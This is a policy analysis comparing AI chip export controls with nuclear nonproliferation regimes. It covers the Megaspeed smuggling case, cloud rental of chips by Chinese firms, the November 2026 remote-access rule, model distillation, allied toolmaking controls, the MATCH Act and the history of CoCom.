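The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export violations, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments confirmed all this on 16 November 2026, but announced no charges against the company.

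Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025, into suspected false declarations about server purchases by Megaspeed and other companies. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether anyone had then sent them elsewhere. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed any offence related to the declarations. They did find that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, so they warned her and barred her from returning. The investigation into Megaspeed and six other people was still open on 12 November.

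The main allegation comes from Bloomberg, whose figures Epoch AI quotes. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding and November 2025. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. These could be in China, or they could have been in storage, in transit or in buildings that Nvidia did not visit. C4ADS adds that Megaspeed has a complicated ownership structure and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show where the chips are.

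Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's trade ministry had found "no evidence" of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has also said that the claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". But the ministry says that it never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, that its visits were routine, and that it is still checking whether anyone re-exported chips, according to Tan's *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026).

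Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). A full count with serial numbers would be much better evidence than any of the statements so far, especially if someone independent of the company checked it. A shortfall wouldn't prove that the missing chips had gone to China, but Megaspeed would have to explain where they were.

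Investigators in each country have only part of the evidence. Singapore has the companies' declarations, Malaysia has the data centres, and American companies have the sales records. Singapore says that Super Micro gave its police limited cooperation, and that American authorities have given little help despite repeated requests since July 2025. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed. The Commerce Secretary agreed to testify to the Senate, and Washington tightened its chip rules the same month.

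### Does watching the middlemen work for chips?

Khan's network was harder to rebuild than a chip-smuggling network is, because it sold knowledge as well as goods and few people could supply that knowledge. Once the authorities had detained or exposed those people, the business could not easily restart, although its customers kept the designs. Chip smuggling takes money, a registered company and a willing buyer. If the authorities close one front company, other people can open another, perhaps in a different country. The routes that C4ADS traced through Vietnam and India suggest that pressure on Malaysia alone would not be enough.

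On the other hand, chip smugglers depend on a few manufacturers. Khan's network could have its parts made in almost any competent workshop, so its suppliers were hard to list in advance. A smuggler of Nvidia chips has to get them from somebody who bought them from Nvidia or one of its server makers. The Singapore charges name just three suppliers. So the most useful middlemen to watch are the first buyers of large orders, whom Nvidia and the server makers can identify before anything ships.

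A port is a worse place to look for smuggled chips, because customs officers there have only hours to pick out a few crates of servers among thousands of legitimate ones. Transit countries still matter, because their officials can visit data centres, demand records and prosecute false declarations. Malaysia's permit rule gives it more power over chips than the Emirates had over centrifuge parts in 2003. But Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, so it is harder to know how many are in the country and therefore how many have left.

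Chip controls can tolerate some leakage, so catching only some of the smugglers still helps. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling had raised China's computing power by a little over half by the end of 2025. If the computing power used in leading training runs grows fivefold a year, that increase lets China keep up for about three months longer. If it grows only 2.5-fold a year, the gain is nearly six months. Stopping half of the smuggled chips would have cut that extra time by about half.

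Three to six months is a modest gain for Chinese buyers who have spent billions of dollars, but the chips also run models for customers, and one company that obtained most of them would gain much more than the national average. The nuclear lesson about intermediaries also applies to chips. Acting against them slows the target down, provided that enforcers keep doing it, because a single success like the interception of the *BBC China* won't end the trade.

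### What early intelligence is worth

Governments had warnings about Khan for almost 30 years. Dutch investigators looked into him after he left in 1975, and a Dutch court convicted him in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but a higher court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. Former Dutch prime minister Ruud Lubbers later said that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to detain Khan so that the agency could watch him instead. Nuclear Engineering International notes that the Dutch tightened their security but that others did not learn from the case, and German centrifuge experts later passed designs to Iraq.

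By 2000, British intelligence had evidence that Khan's network was supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By 2002 it knew about the network's base in Dubai and factory in Malaysia. The British and Americans kept watching until late 2003, partly to understand the whole network before revealing what they knew. If they had seized an early shipment, Khan's associates might have moved their operations and started again.

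Waiting worked in Libya because the country could not assemble what it had bought. Elsewhere the delay did lasting damage, because later seizures could not take back knowledge that had already been passed on. Iran had its drawings by the late 1980s, and North Korea received centrifuges, designs and a list of the equipment to buy for making thousands more.

Delayed enforcement does harm sooner with chips than with nuclear equipment, but the harm fades faster. A Chinese company can put smuggled servers to work within weeks, so investigators are unlikely to find them still in their boxes. Those servers matter less as they age, but the trade can grow a great deal while officials build a case. Nearly three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate was smuggled in 2025, after journalists had described the trade in detail.

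Prosecutors need time to prove a crime, but a seller can refuse an order on suspicion. In the Super Micro case, BIS put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed at least six months after the Commerce Department began investigating, and officials have not said how much Megaspeed bought in the meantime. A temporary hold would have been unfair to Megaspeed if it turns out to be innocent, since a data centre company can lose customers while it waits for chips. But a hold can be lifted and the chips delivered late, while a diverted shipment is almost impossible to recover. For orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars, officials should usually stop the sale before they finish the investigation.

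## Renting computing power and copying models

A Chinese AI company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips may be able to rent them in another country instead of smuggling them. Until November 2026, US rules allowed this no matter how many chips the company used. The chips stay where the exporter sent them, so neither a customs officer nor a location check would find anything wrong. Chip controls also don't stop people from copying a trained model, since it is a file.

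### How a company trains a model on someone else's chips

Renting is normal in the AI industry. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud providers, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A developer rents a number of chips for a set period, uploads its code and training data, and starts the training run remotely. The chips need fast connections to one another, but the developer can send instructions, watch the results and download the weights from another continent. It can also download partly trained copies saved during the run.

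Distance is not much of a problem for running a model either. A signal between Beijing and southern Malaysia, about 4,500 kilometres apart, takes at least 45 milliseconds for the round trip, a delay that a person waiting for an answer would hardly notice.

Export controls didn't cover renting computing power because they apply to the movement of goods, software and know-how. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS decided in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its rules didn't cover providing computing power through the cloud. Letting a foreign customer use a machine over a network was therefore not an export, although sending a chip abroad or making software available for download there was.

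Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, even if the buyer is elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this rule in May. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore couldn't buy a rack of H100s without a licence, but it could rent the same rack from a Malaysian company.

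### Enrichment as a service

Electricity companies buy enrichment much as customers rent computing power. Few own centrifuges. Instead, they have uranium hexafluoride delivered to a firm such as Urenco, pay per separative work unit (SWU), and get back uranium enriched to the level in their contract, usually between 3 and 5 per cent.

The utility, though, receives a cylinder of uranium that inspectors can weigh and sample. In a state under full safeguards, the IAEA keeps account of that uranium until long after it leaves the reactor as spent fuel. The supplier knows exactly how enriched it is. Uranium at 5 per cent has already had most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapon grade, but the customer would need its own centrifuges to enrich it further. The utility also has to keep buying fuel because the reactor uses it up.

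A customer who rents computing power receives data. The provider knows how many chips the customer used and for how long, but often not what they computed. A trained model needs no further processing before use, and using it doesn't wear it out. If a dispute arises after a training run, the cloud provider can't take back the model, whereas an enrichment company can refuse a customer's next delivery, and the reactor will need fuel from another supplier in a year or two.

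The comparison works better for running models, because inference uses up computing power much as a reactor uses up fuel. A company that rents chips to answer its users' questions will keep needing them for as long as it offers the service.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Cloud companies don't publish how much US computing power they rent to China. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The wide range mainly reflects how little people outside the industry know.

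The top of the range is the computing power China could have rented if nobody else had wanted it. King started from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main American designers had sold by the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American developers use leaves 11 million, and a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers lowers the total to about 9 million. The bottom of the range comes from press reports of actual rentals. King thinks the truth is probably near the bottom if those reports are accurate, although reporters are unlikely to have found every deal. A ChinaTalk simulation that King cites gave a figure of about 1 million.

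King calculates that renting even a modest share of the American cloud could be raising China's computing power by more than 60 per cent. The percentage depends on what counts as China's own. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, and renting another 670,000 would raise that by a third. Either way, Chinese companies were probably renting at least as much computing power as smugglers had brought in, and doing so legally.

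ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million for the whole country, including rented chips, is based on two estimates. One analyst worked from the supply of chips and the other from what Chinese companies need them for, and they didn't share their figures until both had finished. Their close agreement makes the figure somewhat more credible, but the second analyst admits that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts.

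Remote access gave Chinese developers better chips than the licensed trade did. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, and that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Nvidia cannot sell B200s to Chinese companies. The H200s it could sell came with a reported limit of 75,000 per customer, according to King, while rented chips had no limit. Chinese customers have also reserved much of the new capacity in South-East Asia for five to seven years.

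### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November without banning renting. It requires anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring an advanced chip to get a licence if they know the chip will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

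"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. Tencent's Japanese order would be about 20 times over the limit even if a B200 were no faster than an H100. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay below it by spreading 5,000 chips over ten linked data centres. A customer that rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers may still avoid the limit. Those scattered chips would be poorly suited to a large training run, but they could run a finished model.

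What a company knows at the time of the transaction matters, and under the rule chip exporters and data centres are expected to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. If a data centre buys chips for local hospitals and later rents them to a Chinese AI company, that change of use can itself need a licence, even if the operator took no part in the original export. An agency that regulates goods can reach this rental service because the licence requirement still applies to the chip after export.

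Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for operators that want the next generation of chips, but less so for those content with the chips they have. BIS will judge applications case by case. It has exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that selects which products or videos to show people.

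A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. But companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than its Malaysian competitor.

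BIS justifies the rule by saying that the models could help to develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. It also calls the change a logical extension of existing controls. That argument is hard to answer, because if training a model on an H100 is dangerous enough to justify refusing to sell the chip, it is about as dangerous when the chip is in Johor. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

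The rule faces legal, institutional and practical objections. Morrison Foerster call its statements about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable", which matters to operators who relied on the 2009 opinion when they signed long contracts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen. BIS will still have to enforce the rule, and at the last count it had about a dozen officers abroad.

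The exemption for recommender systems may be the hardest part to police. ByteDance, for example, runs video apps that depend on recommendations and also trains language models. The same chips can do both, and an operator may not be able to tell which job the chips are doing.

### What the rule may do to Moonshot and Z.AI

Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). It normally releases a major model every six months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas access.

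If each release brings the same improvement as before, that would halve Moonshot's rate of progress. Over two years it would make one year's progress and fall a further year behind. That is a large effect for one rule. But a model that takes twice as long to release may also improve more, and Moonshot could rent more chips inside China, which the rule on foreign data centres wouldn't prevent. Alibaba has large data centres of its own, so it should suffer less.

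The evidence so far consists of company expectations relayed by unnamed sources. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delays partly to OpenAI and Anthropic making it harder for others to train on their models' answers. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and was already late when the rule arrived. The rule could push the release into 2027, but it can't have caused all of the delay.

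### Rented chips as leverage

A government that wants influence over a rival might still prefer renting to selling. Suppliers keep very different powers in each case:

| Arrangement | What the customer gets | What the supplier can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge sale | The machine and everything it makes | Spare parts |
| Enrichment service | A measured amount of uranium | The next delivery |
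| Chip sale | The chip for its working life | Support and newer chips |
| Chip rental | The results of the computing | Any further use |

A provider can end a customer's access in minutes. It can also measure that access without reading the customer's code, because billing records put a ceiling on any training run. A customer that rented 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, could have performed at most:

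10,000 × 10^15 × 2.6 million = 2.6 × 10^25 operations

At a realistic 40 per cent of peak speed, the total would be about 10^25 operations, half of what it took to train GPT-4. No inspector could make a similar estimate for 10,000 chips that a smuggler had sold in Shenzhen.

Knowing how much a customer used has limited value if the provider doesn't know who the customer is. Banks have long had to identify their clients under "know your customer" rules, and the US government has begun to ask the same of companies that rent out chips. Under the January 2026 rule on H200-class exports, the recipient has to screen remote users, and the applicant has to list those with ties to China and seven other places (Federal Register, 2026). A shell company can get past a careless check, as it can with chip sales. But a shell company that rents chips has to keep paying and connecting, so the provider has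 more than one chance to notice the deception.

The case for steering Chinese developers towards rented chips is that if relations broke down, they could lose access and be left with only the chips they own. Chips sold to them in 2026, by contrast, will probably still be useful in 2030. While they rented, their engineers would keep using American hardware, and Huawei would have fewer customers to learn from. The US has tried something similar with friendlier countries. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited many of them to about 50,000 H100s each over three years, but Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out that they could have got around the limit by working with cloud companies that the US government had vetted.

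However, a cut-off may come too late. If a provider stops a 90-day training run on day 60, the customer has probably saved its progress and can finish the last third on other chips, though more slowly. A customer that expects to lose access will also keep buying Chinese chips as insurance, just as European governments kept building enrichment plants while they bought American fuel. And a cloud company with a seven-year contract has a strong reason to lobby against ever cutting off its customer.

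The supplier also has to collect the information that renting makes available. King knows of no provider that tells the US government how much it rents to China. ChinaTalk argued that the government should be able to examine cloud companies' operations, even without obstructing them, because it can't otherwise tell whether its chip controls are working. For years, then, the United States accepted the main drawback of renting, that Chinese companies could train on its best chips, without collecting the information that would have given it some benefit in return.

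For inference, renting out chips looks clearly better than selling them, because the customer needs continued access. For training, the advantage is smaller and depends on providers reporting large runs before the runs finish. BIS could make such reporting a condition of the licences it grants under the November rule.

### A model can travel without the chips

The largest open models take up about a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A fast office connection carries 10^9 bits a second, so it could send a whole model abroad in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours, with no border inspection.

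Copying a model often requires no theft, because many developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish the weights of some of their models. Anyone can then download them, and the developer can't recall them. This weakens customer checks in a way that has no counterpart in uranium enrichment. A cloud provider may establish that its customer is a Beijing start-up with no military ties, but if the start-up publishes the model it trains, armies and criminals can use it too.

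Theft of a model is also harder to notice than theft of uranium. Nuclear accounting detects missing material, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Khan's copying of Urenco's centrifuge designs is a closer comparison. Yet Pakistan needed years of engineering to turn those designs into working machines, while a thief with a terabyte of weights and 16 H100s could have the model running within days, perhaps hours.

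The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a US export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private. The November 2026 rule removed that control, as Morrison Foerster note, but little changed because BIS had never enforced the framework. A licence requirement wouldn't have stopped theft, but it would have applied to an American developer that wanted to put its weights in a foreign data centre, and BIS could have asked how well the data centre protected them before granting a licence. American export rules now cover 760 rented chips in Malaysia, but they no longer specifically control model weights, including any that a million chips in Tennessee might produce.

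### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can also imitate a model without ever obtaining its weights. In distillation, it sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The computing this takes is small. Training requires about six operations for each of the model's active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses at each step) and each token, or fragment of text. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 billion tokens of collected answers, both invented but plausible figures, that comes to:

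6 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^21 operations

A cluster just under the November rule's limit could do this computation in about five and a half hours. The computation is less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10^27 operations that a leading model may have taken to train.

The sum understates the cost of distillation because it leaves out the cost of the model being trained. That model must already be fairly capable, though the developer may be able to download one for free. It also learns best what its developers thought to ask the stronger model about, so copying how the stronger model solves programming problems is much more manageable than copying everything it can do.

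Distillation usually goes through a service, so the stronger model's owner can limit it, just as a cloud provider can limit computing. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, can close suspicious accounts or give less detailed answers. But a company collecting training data can look much like one with many customer questions, and it can divide its requests among many accounts. Owners of open-weight models can't do any of this once people run the models on their own machines.

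The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that Chinese developers have long relied on both rented chips and distillation. If so, restrictions on the two reinforce each other. A developer short of chips has a greater need for another model's answers, and one that loses access to those answers has to run more of its own experiments, which require chips.

### What chip controls still protect

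Once a copy of a model is available, chip controls can't keep a rival from having it, but they can limit how much the rival can use it. A data centre at the November rule's limit could run nearly 50 copies of a very large model, while the 670,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies may have been renting could run about 42,000. That difference matters a great deal to a government that wants AI agents working throughout its economy or armed forces, but much less to someone looking for one serious flaw in a power grid's software, since a single copy may be enough for that.

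Chips also matter for developing the next model. A company that only copies will have roughly what the leader released some months ago. To get ahead, it has to run its own experiments, which require chips. Export controls can slow that work even if the company can obtain every published or stolen model.

Chip export controls do less to keep an imitator far behind. Suppose a rival can copy each leading model within six months of its release. The rival's best model will then never be much more than six months behind the best one on sale, even if the rival has only a hundredth of the leader's chips. To widen that gap, the leader would have to guard its weights better, restrict who can query its models, or delay releasing them, and an export licence for chips can't do any of these.

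## Supplier agreement and American reach abroad

A government can license only the exporters it has power over, and many of the tools, memory chips and optics that AI chips depend on come from companies outside the United States. Nuclear suppliers had the same problem and dealt with it mainly by agreeing on common rules. Washington has understandings with some chip suppliers too, but it has relied much more on extending American law to their factories.

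### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group works

The NSG, which grew out of talks that followed India's 1974 nuclear test, has no treaty and no secretariat of its own. Its 48 member governments agree on guidelines, and each writes them into its own export law, issues its own licences and prosecutes its own companies. Since 1992, members have agreed to sell trigger-list goods to a state without nuclear weapons only if it has put all its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. For dual-use goods, each government judges the risk of a sale, but members tell one another about the sales they refuse.

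The Nuclear Suppliers Group makes decisions by consensus, so any member can block one. This made it easier for the Soviet Union to take part from the start, because the Western members could never outvote it. The two sides were in an arms race, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. China joined in 2004. A voting system might have produced stricter rules, but a major exporter that lost a vote could have left and sold what it liked.

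Consensus also made the group slow. The members published their guidelines in 1978 and did not meet again as a group until 1991. They adopted the dual-use list only in 1992, after Iraq had bought much of what it needed. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that members stop selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that didn't already have a working plant. The members took until 2011 to agree on new rules, which set conditions for such sales instead of banning them.

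The best-known compromise concerns India, whose first nuclear test led to the group's creation. India never signed the NPT and tested more weapons in 1998. It was also a big market, and the United States, France and Russia, among the group's most powerful members, wanted to sell it reactors, but the 1992 rule stood in the way. In September 2008, after Washington pressed reluctant members such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand to give way, the group exempted India from that rule, the largest exception it has made.

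The Nuclear Suppliers Group cannot punish a member that bends its guidelines. After joining, China built new reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an older agreement covered them. Other members objected but could do nothing more.

### How American law reaches a Korean factory

The foreign direct product rule works without any such agreement. Suppose that a Chinese company orders high-bandwidth memory from a Samsung plant in South Korea. Under the US rules of December 2024, the sale goes through three tests:

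1. **The product.** The American control list covers memory stacks above a certain speed for their size, which includes all the HBM on the market when BIS wrote the rule.
2. **How Samsung made it.** The plant uses American machines, or machines built with American technology, so the memory counts as a direct product of that technology.
3. **The destination.** The buyer is in China.

Samsung therefore needs an American licence, although the memory never enters the United States and no American handles it. If Samsung sold without one, BIS could fine it or stop American companies from supplying its factories with machines, parts and software. CSIS notes that South Korea might get an exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

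The version for chipmaking tools reaches even further. It can cover a foreign machine that contains any American chip, and a chip counts as American if the factory that made it used American equipment. CSIS reads this definition as covering practically every chip, and every modern chipmaking tool contains chips.

The United States has a milder form of this reach in nuclear trade. A country that buys American reactor fuel usually needs Washington's permission to reprocess it. But the buyer's government accepts that condition beforehand in a formal agreement, whereas South Korea's government never agreed to the chip rule that covers Samsung.

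### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls in 2023 after talks with Washington. The Dutch require a licence to export certain advanced chipmaking tools, including some DUV machines, and Japan requires one for 23 types of equipment. Neither set of rules names China.

The Dutch and Japanese controls are weaker than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export administration, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal did not stop Dutch and Japanese citizens from helping advanced chip factories in China. It also included no blacklist of Chinese companies and no special limits on selling parts to Chinese toolmakers. American firms couldn't make such sales, so they stood to lose business to competitors in allied countries.

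The controls also came late. Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023, five months after the American rules, but the Japanese controls took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

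Part of the difference is legal, because most American allies built their export laws around multilateral lists aimed at weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that includes Russia and decides by consensus, maintains the list for conventional arms and related dual-use goods. Adding an item can take three years, and the group's founding document rules out measures against any particular state. The European Union has no equivalent of the American list of restricted buyers, so it would have to use sanctions law to block sales to a named Chinese company.

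Allied governments also lack an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so their companies can avoid export controls by moving production abroad. When Japan restricted exports of some chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms began making them at subsidiaries in South Korea.

But CSIS concludes that a government that wants to control chipmaking tools can usually find a legal way to do so. The Dutch used a clause in EU law that lets a member state control unlisted goods for public security, and Japan used a 1949 trade act.

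American claims of authority over foreign sales have sometimes helped to produce allied controls. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over sales of two of ASML's DUV models to advanced Chinese factories, however little American content the machines had. Eleven months later the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for both models, and ASML began applying to it for licences instead of to the United States. When BIS extended its rule on chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan.

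### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon set a deadline for this process. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which senators from both parties introduced in April, would require officials to start talks with allied toolmaking countries as soon as it became law. After 150 days, they would have to certify, for each country, either that it had matched the American controls or that diplomacy had failed. If it had failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that country's tools. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was already taking concrete steps.

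If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the extension. The Dutch took about six months to bring their 2023 controls into force, so a willing government could probably meet the deadline.

The Senate text covers all immersion DUV machines, along with other tools that China can't make well enough or in large enough numbers to meet 75 per cent of demand from China and a few other countries. Allies would have to block these tools from all of China, except for existing foreign-owned factories there. They would also have to refuse to sell to or service Chinese plants that make advanced chips, and any plant belonging to Huawei, SMIC or a Chinese toolmaker. Once an ally adopted equivalent controls, Commerce could withdraw the American ones.

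Much of this power already exists. In *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) argues that servicing by American and allied firms is speeding up China's work on its own immersion machines, and that current US rules offer a response. The bill's main change would be to require Commerce to use its authority. The bill describes a negotiated agreement with "positive incentives" as the best way to align controls, but it calls only for officials to assess such incentives and provides no money for them.

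The Dutch have opposed the bill since the spring. In June, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) reported that Dutch ministers were in Washington to discuss it for the second time in a short period. In November the trade minister told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Five other EU countries, including Germany and France, backed the Dutch at a ministers' meeting on 30 November. The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). The Dutch parliament has since written to Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress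 to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

These protests have won only a partial concession. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that negotiators softened the servicing ban, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China. House and Senate leaders have agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package, along with the Chip Security Act and a third bill on chip sales. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), and Faisal says this was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress had not held its final votes by 5 December, so the terms could change again.

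### What happened to CoCom

The NSG tries to keep any new country from getting the bomb, whereas the chip controls are meant to hold back one great power. The closest precedent for that aim is CoCom, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and China. Members met regularly in Paris and agreed on common lists of controlled goods, but they had no treaty because several governments didn't want to advertise that they were discriminating against Moscow. CoCom had 17 members when it closed in 1994.

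It probably slowed the Soviet military down, though nobody can say by how much. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had helped to give the United States a lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet spying and illicit buying had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade. (The Pentagon favoured stricter controls, so it had a reason to stress how much the Soviets were getting.)

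In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) draw three lessons from CoCom: control lists grow, the target gets the technology anyway, and the suppliers quarrel. They expect all three problems to be worse with China.

CoCom's lists grew partly because civilian technology also helps armies. By the late 1970s American officials wanted to control know-how as well as products, and an influential Pentagon report argued that even commercial computers would help the Soviets develop advanced technology. Politicians also had little to gain from taking anything off the lists. The chip rules have grown in much the same way. In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirements to 43 more countries, and in December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment.

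But Washington has also loosened its chip policy by withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule and deciding to allow H200 sales. CoCom's history suggests that loosening controls could harm cooperation as much as expanding them does. During the détente of the 1970s, Washington asked for many exceptions for its own companies, and other members followed. Japan's Toshiba at first refused to sell the Soviets the machine tools that later helped make their submarines quieter, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. When Washington asks the Dutch to give up sales of chipmaking machines, they can now point to the $2.4 billion that Nvidia made in a single quarter from selling less advanced chips to China.

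The evidence on leaks is more mixed. The Soviets stole or bought a great deal of technology, but their factories were bad at using it. Managers had to meet production quotas, and trying a new process put the quota at risk. Lind and Mastanduno argue that China, by contrast, can get banned technology and has companies that know how to exploit it. They also suggest that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation.

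For software that is plausible, because Chinese developers have learned to train good models on fewer chips. It looks much less likely for hardware. Huawei still produces only a small fraction of what Nvidia does, mainly because it is short of memory. The Soviet record also gives the controls some support. Copying Western chips kept Soviet engineers behind, because the industry had moved on by the time they finished. China also has to catch up with an industry that keeps advancing, though it has better engineers and far more customers to fund the effort.

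The warning about quarrels has proved the most accurate. The worst quarrel came after Poland's communist government declared martial law in 1981. The United States imposed sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe, and in June 1982 extended them to European companies that used American technology. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts. Even Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and a close ally of President Reagan, said that "we have been deeply wounded by a friend". Reagan lifted the sanctions that November.

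Lind and Mastanduno nevertheless advise against creating a new CoCom, which Wolf and others have proposed. They think a formal body would force countries like South Korea to choose openly between Washington and Beijing, and would tempt American politicians to add other aims, such as human rights. This worry is reasonable, but they also observe that separate talks with each government give China time to stockpile. A small informal group of toolmaking countries whose members announced their rules on the same day would avoid much of both problems. CoCom also began informally, for similar reasons.

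### Who wants the controls and who pays for them

Most countries have their own reasons to want fewer nuclear powers, and nearly all have signed the NPT. A government that refuses to sell Libya a centrifuge plant helps enforce a promise Libya made in that treaty. Some developing countries have long complained that the NSG is a rich exporters' club, but few of them want their neighbours to have nuclear weapons.

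No treaty forbids China from owning AI chips, so it breaks no promise by buying them. The export controls mainly serve an American goal, and foreign suppliers bear much of the cost.

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | CoCom | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 48 governments | 17 by the end | No group: US rules plus separate Dutch and Japanese ones |
| **Decisions** | Consensus | Consensus | Washington acts, then presses others to follow |
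| **Target** | Any new nuclear state | The Soviet bloc and China | Mainly China |
| **Target's weight in trade** | Usually small | The Soviet bloc had at most 10 per cent of members' trade | China is the largest trading partner of several suppliers |

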